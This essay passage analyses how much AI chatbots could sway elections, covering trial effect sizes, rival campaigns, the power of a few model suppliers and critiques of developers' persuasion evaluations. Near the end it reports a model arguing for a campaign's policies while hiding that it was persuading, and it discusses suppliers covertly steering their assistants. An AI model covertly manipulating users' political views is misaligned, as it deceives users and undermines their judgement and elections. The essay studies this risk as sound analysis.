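The 1 per cent figure is roughly the response to the Meta advertisement, and 13 per cent is the upper estimate of the share of eligible British voters who used a chatbot to look up election information in 2024. The figures in the last column are probably far too high, because people who have heard an argument nine times have little left to learn from it. But an assistant could make a different argument each time, and no trial in this literature has followed people through months of such conversations.

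These are points on a rating scale, not votes. Suppose a voter supports a candidate whenever she rates him above 50. Raising everyone's rating by 1.9 points changes the votes only of people who had rated him between 48.1 and 50. If voters were spread evenly along the scale, that would be 1.9 per cent of those who had the conversation. In a polarised election, most voters are near the ends of the scale, and perhaps only 0.2 per cent are at each point near the middle, so 0.38 per cent would switch. If 30 per cent of people talked to the AI, 0.57 per cent of the electorate would switch in the even case and 0.11 per cent in the polarised one.

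Even a shift of the smaller size could decide a very close race. But the 1.9 points come from policy questions, and a voter who changes her mind about a policy may still vote for the same candidate.

### Rivals with the same tools

The estimate also assumes that every conversation favours the same side. If 60 per cent favour one side and 40 per cent the other, four fifths of the effect cancels out, and a shift of 0.57 points becomes 0.11. Rival campaigns can rent similar models, so past elections would lead us to expect this kind of cancelling.

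The psychologist Tom Stafford gives a more hopeful reason to expect a balance. In *Language models are persuasive*, he writes that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and have no magic words that bypass judgement. If he is right, the other side can answer with evidence of its own. But the most persuasive models also made more false claims, and rebutting each one takes time.

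Rivals may not have equally good tools either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that a campaign with access to the most capable AI could beat one with a stronger case or more talented advocates. Chen and colleagues found clear differences between companies' models, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. On college fees, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8. A gap of this size would give one side an advantage, though a much smaller one than it would have with no opponent.

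### When a few suppliers decide what models argue

The argument that rival messages will limit AI's influence is weakest when the persuader is the company that runs the assistant. A political party can answer a rival's advertisement with its own, but it cannot insert a reply into someone's private conversation with ChatGPT. A few companies supply the assistants most people use, and a change to one of their models can push all its users in the same direction at once.

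The supplier also controls a model's later training and its instructions, and can change both without users seeing the change. In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, training and instructions mattered more to persuasion than personal data did. Models are unlikely to refuse instructions to persuade. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the models agreed to argue for the assigned side in every conversation.

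A supplier might use this power for its own ends, but others might also obtain it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* suggests that companies funded by advertising might sell control over their models' biases to the highest bidder. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, though generally sceptical, warns that governments which control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the technology. Chen and colleagues worry that malicious actors could gain control of widely used systems.

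Several things would limit a supplier who tried this. Ordinary conversations have not detectably moved people towards a model's own position, so the supplier would need to instruct or train the model to persuade. Users would still hear from friends, television and other companies' assistants. Competing suppliers might favour different positions, though a government that regulated them all could prevent that.

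A biased assistant is also easier to investigate than a biased feed in one respect, because an outsider can ask it the same question thousands of times and compare the answers without needing the company's data. Such testing would probably reveal a bias that appeared for every user, but it could miss one that appeared only for certain users or only in the last week of a campaign.

The historical record is therefore little guide to how far a dominant AI supplier could sway an election, though none of this shows that a supplier has tried. Campaigns had small effects while competing for attention against organised opponents, and a dominant supplier would face less competition and less organised opposition. The closest precedents are probably Fox News and X, whose effects were modest but clearly larger than those of a typical advertisement.

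### Why beating experts is not control

Some people infer the opposite, that an AI which out-argues world-champion debaters must be able to make people believe anything. AI did consistently outperform humans in those trials. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, and the highest was 4 points below AI's average. They estimated that a new persuader from any of their groups would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating AI.

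But this consistency shows how AI compares with other persuaders, not how much it changes people's opinions. Elite debaters moved opinions by only 8.3 points, so AI could outperform all of them and still leave most people's opinions roughly unchanged. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 52 per cent still did not support it straight after talking with AI.

A campaign can win without controlling voters, however, because if two sides are otherwise equal, the one with a slightly better persuader will gain more votes. The trials with debaters are good evidence that AI could matter in such contests, but poor evidence that AI could make a particular official change a decision he cares about.

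A long relationship with a chatbot might give it more influence over a person than the single conversations in these trials did. The trials can't rule this out, and neither can the historical record, since advertisements have never involved daily conversations with one person over a year.

### How developers have measured the risk

AI developers' tests of persuasion have left out much of this. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticise that assessment because it relied mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive the model's messages were. Such judgements rarely match how much messages change opinions, so the true risk could have been much higher or lower.

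Anthropic's 2024 evaluation avoided this problem by asking people for their views before and after they read an argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues still doubted its comparison of AI with human writers, partly because people who read the human arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants.

Both evaluations measured how a message affects people once it reaches them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues argue that a risk assessment should also cover how many people it would reach and at what cost. By that standard, a mediocre persuader inside a popular assistant could be a much greater risk to an election than a brilliant one that nobody wants to talk to.

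A fuller assessment would also test which instructions a model accepts. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra argued for the campaign's policies under an instruction to hide that it was trying to persuade. A developer could train its models to refuse such an instruction, or to reveal their purpose when they follow it. That would restrain outside campaigns that pay to use the model, but not the developer itself.
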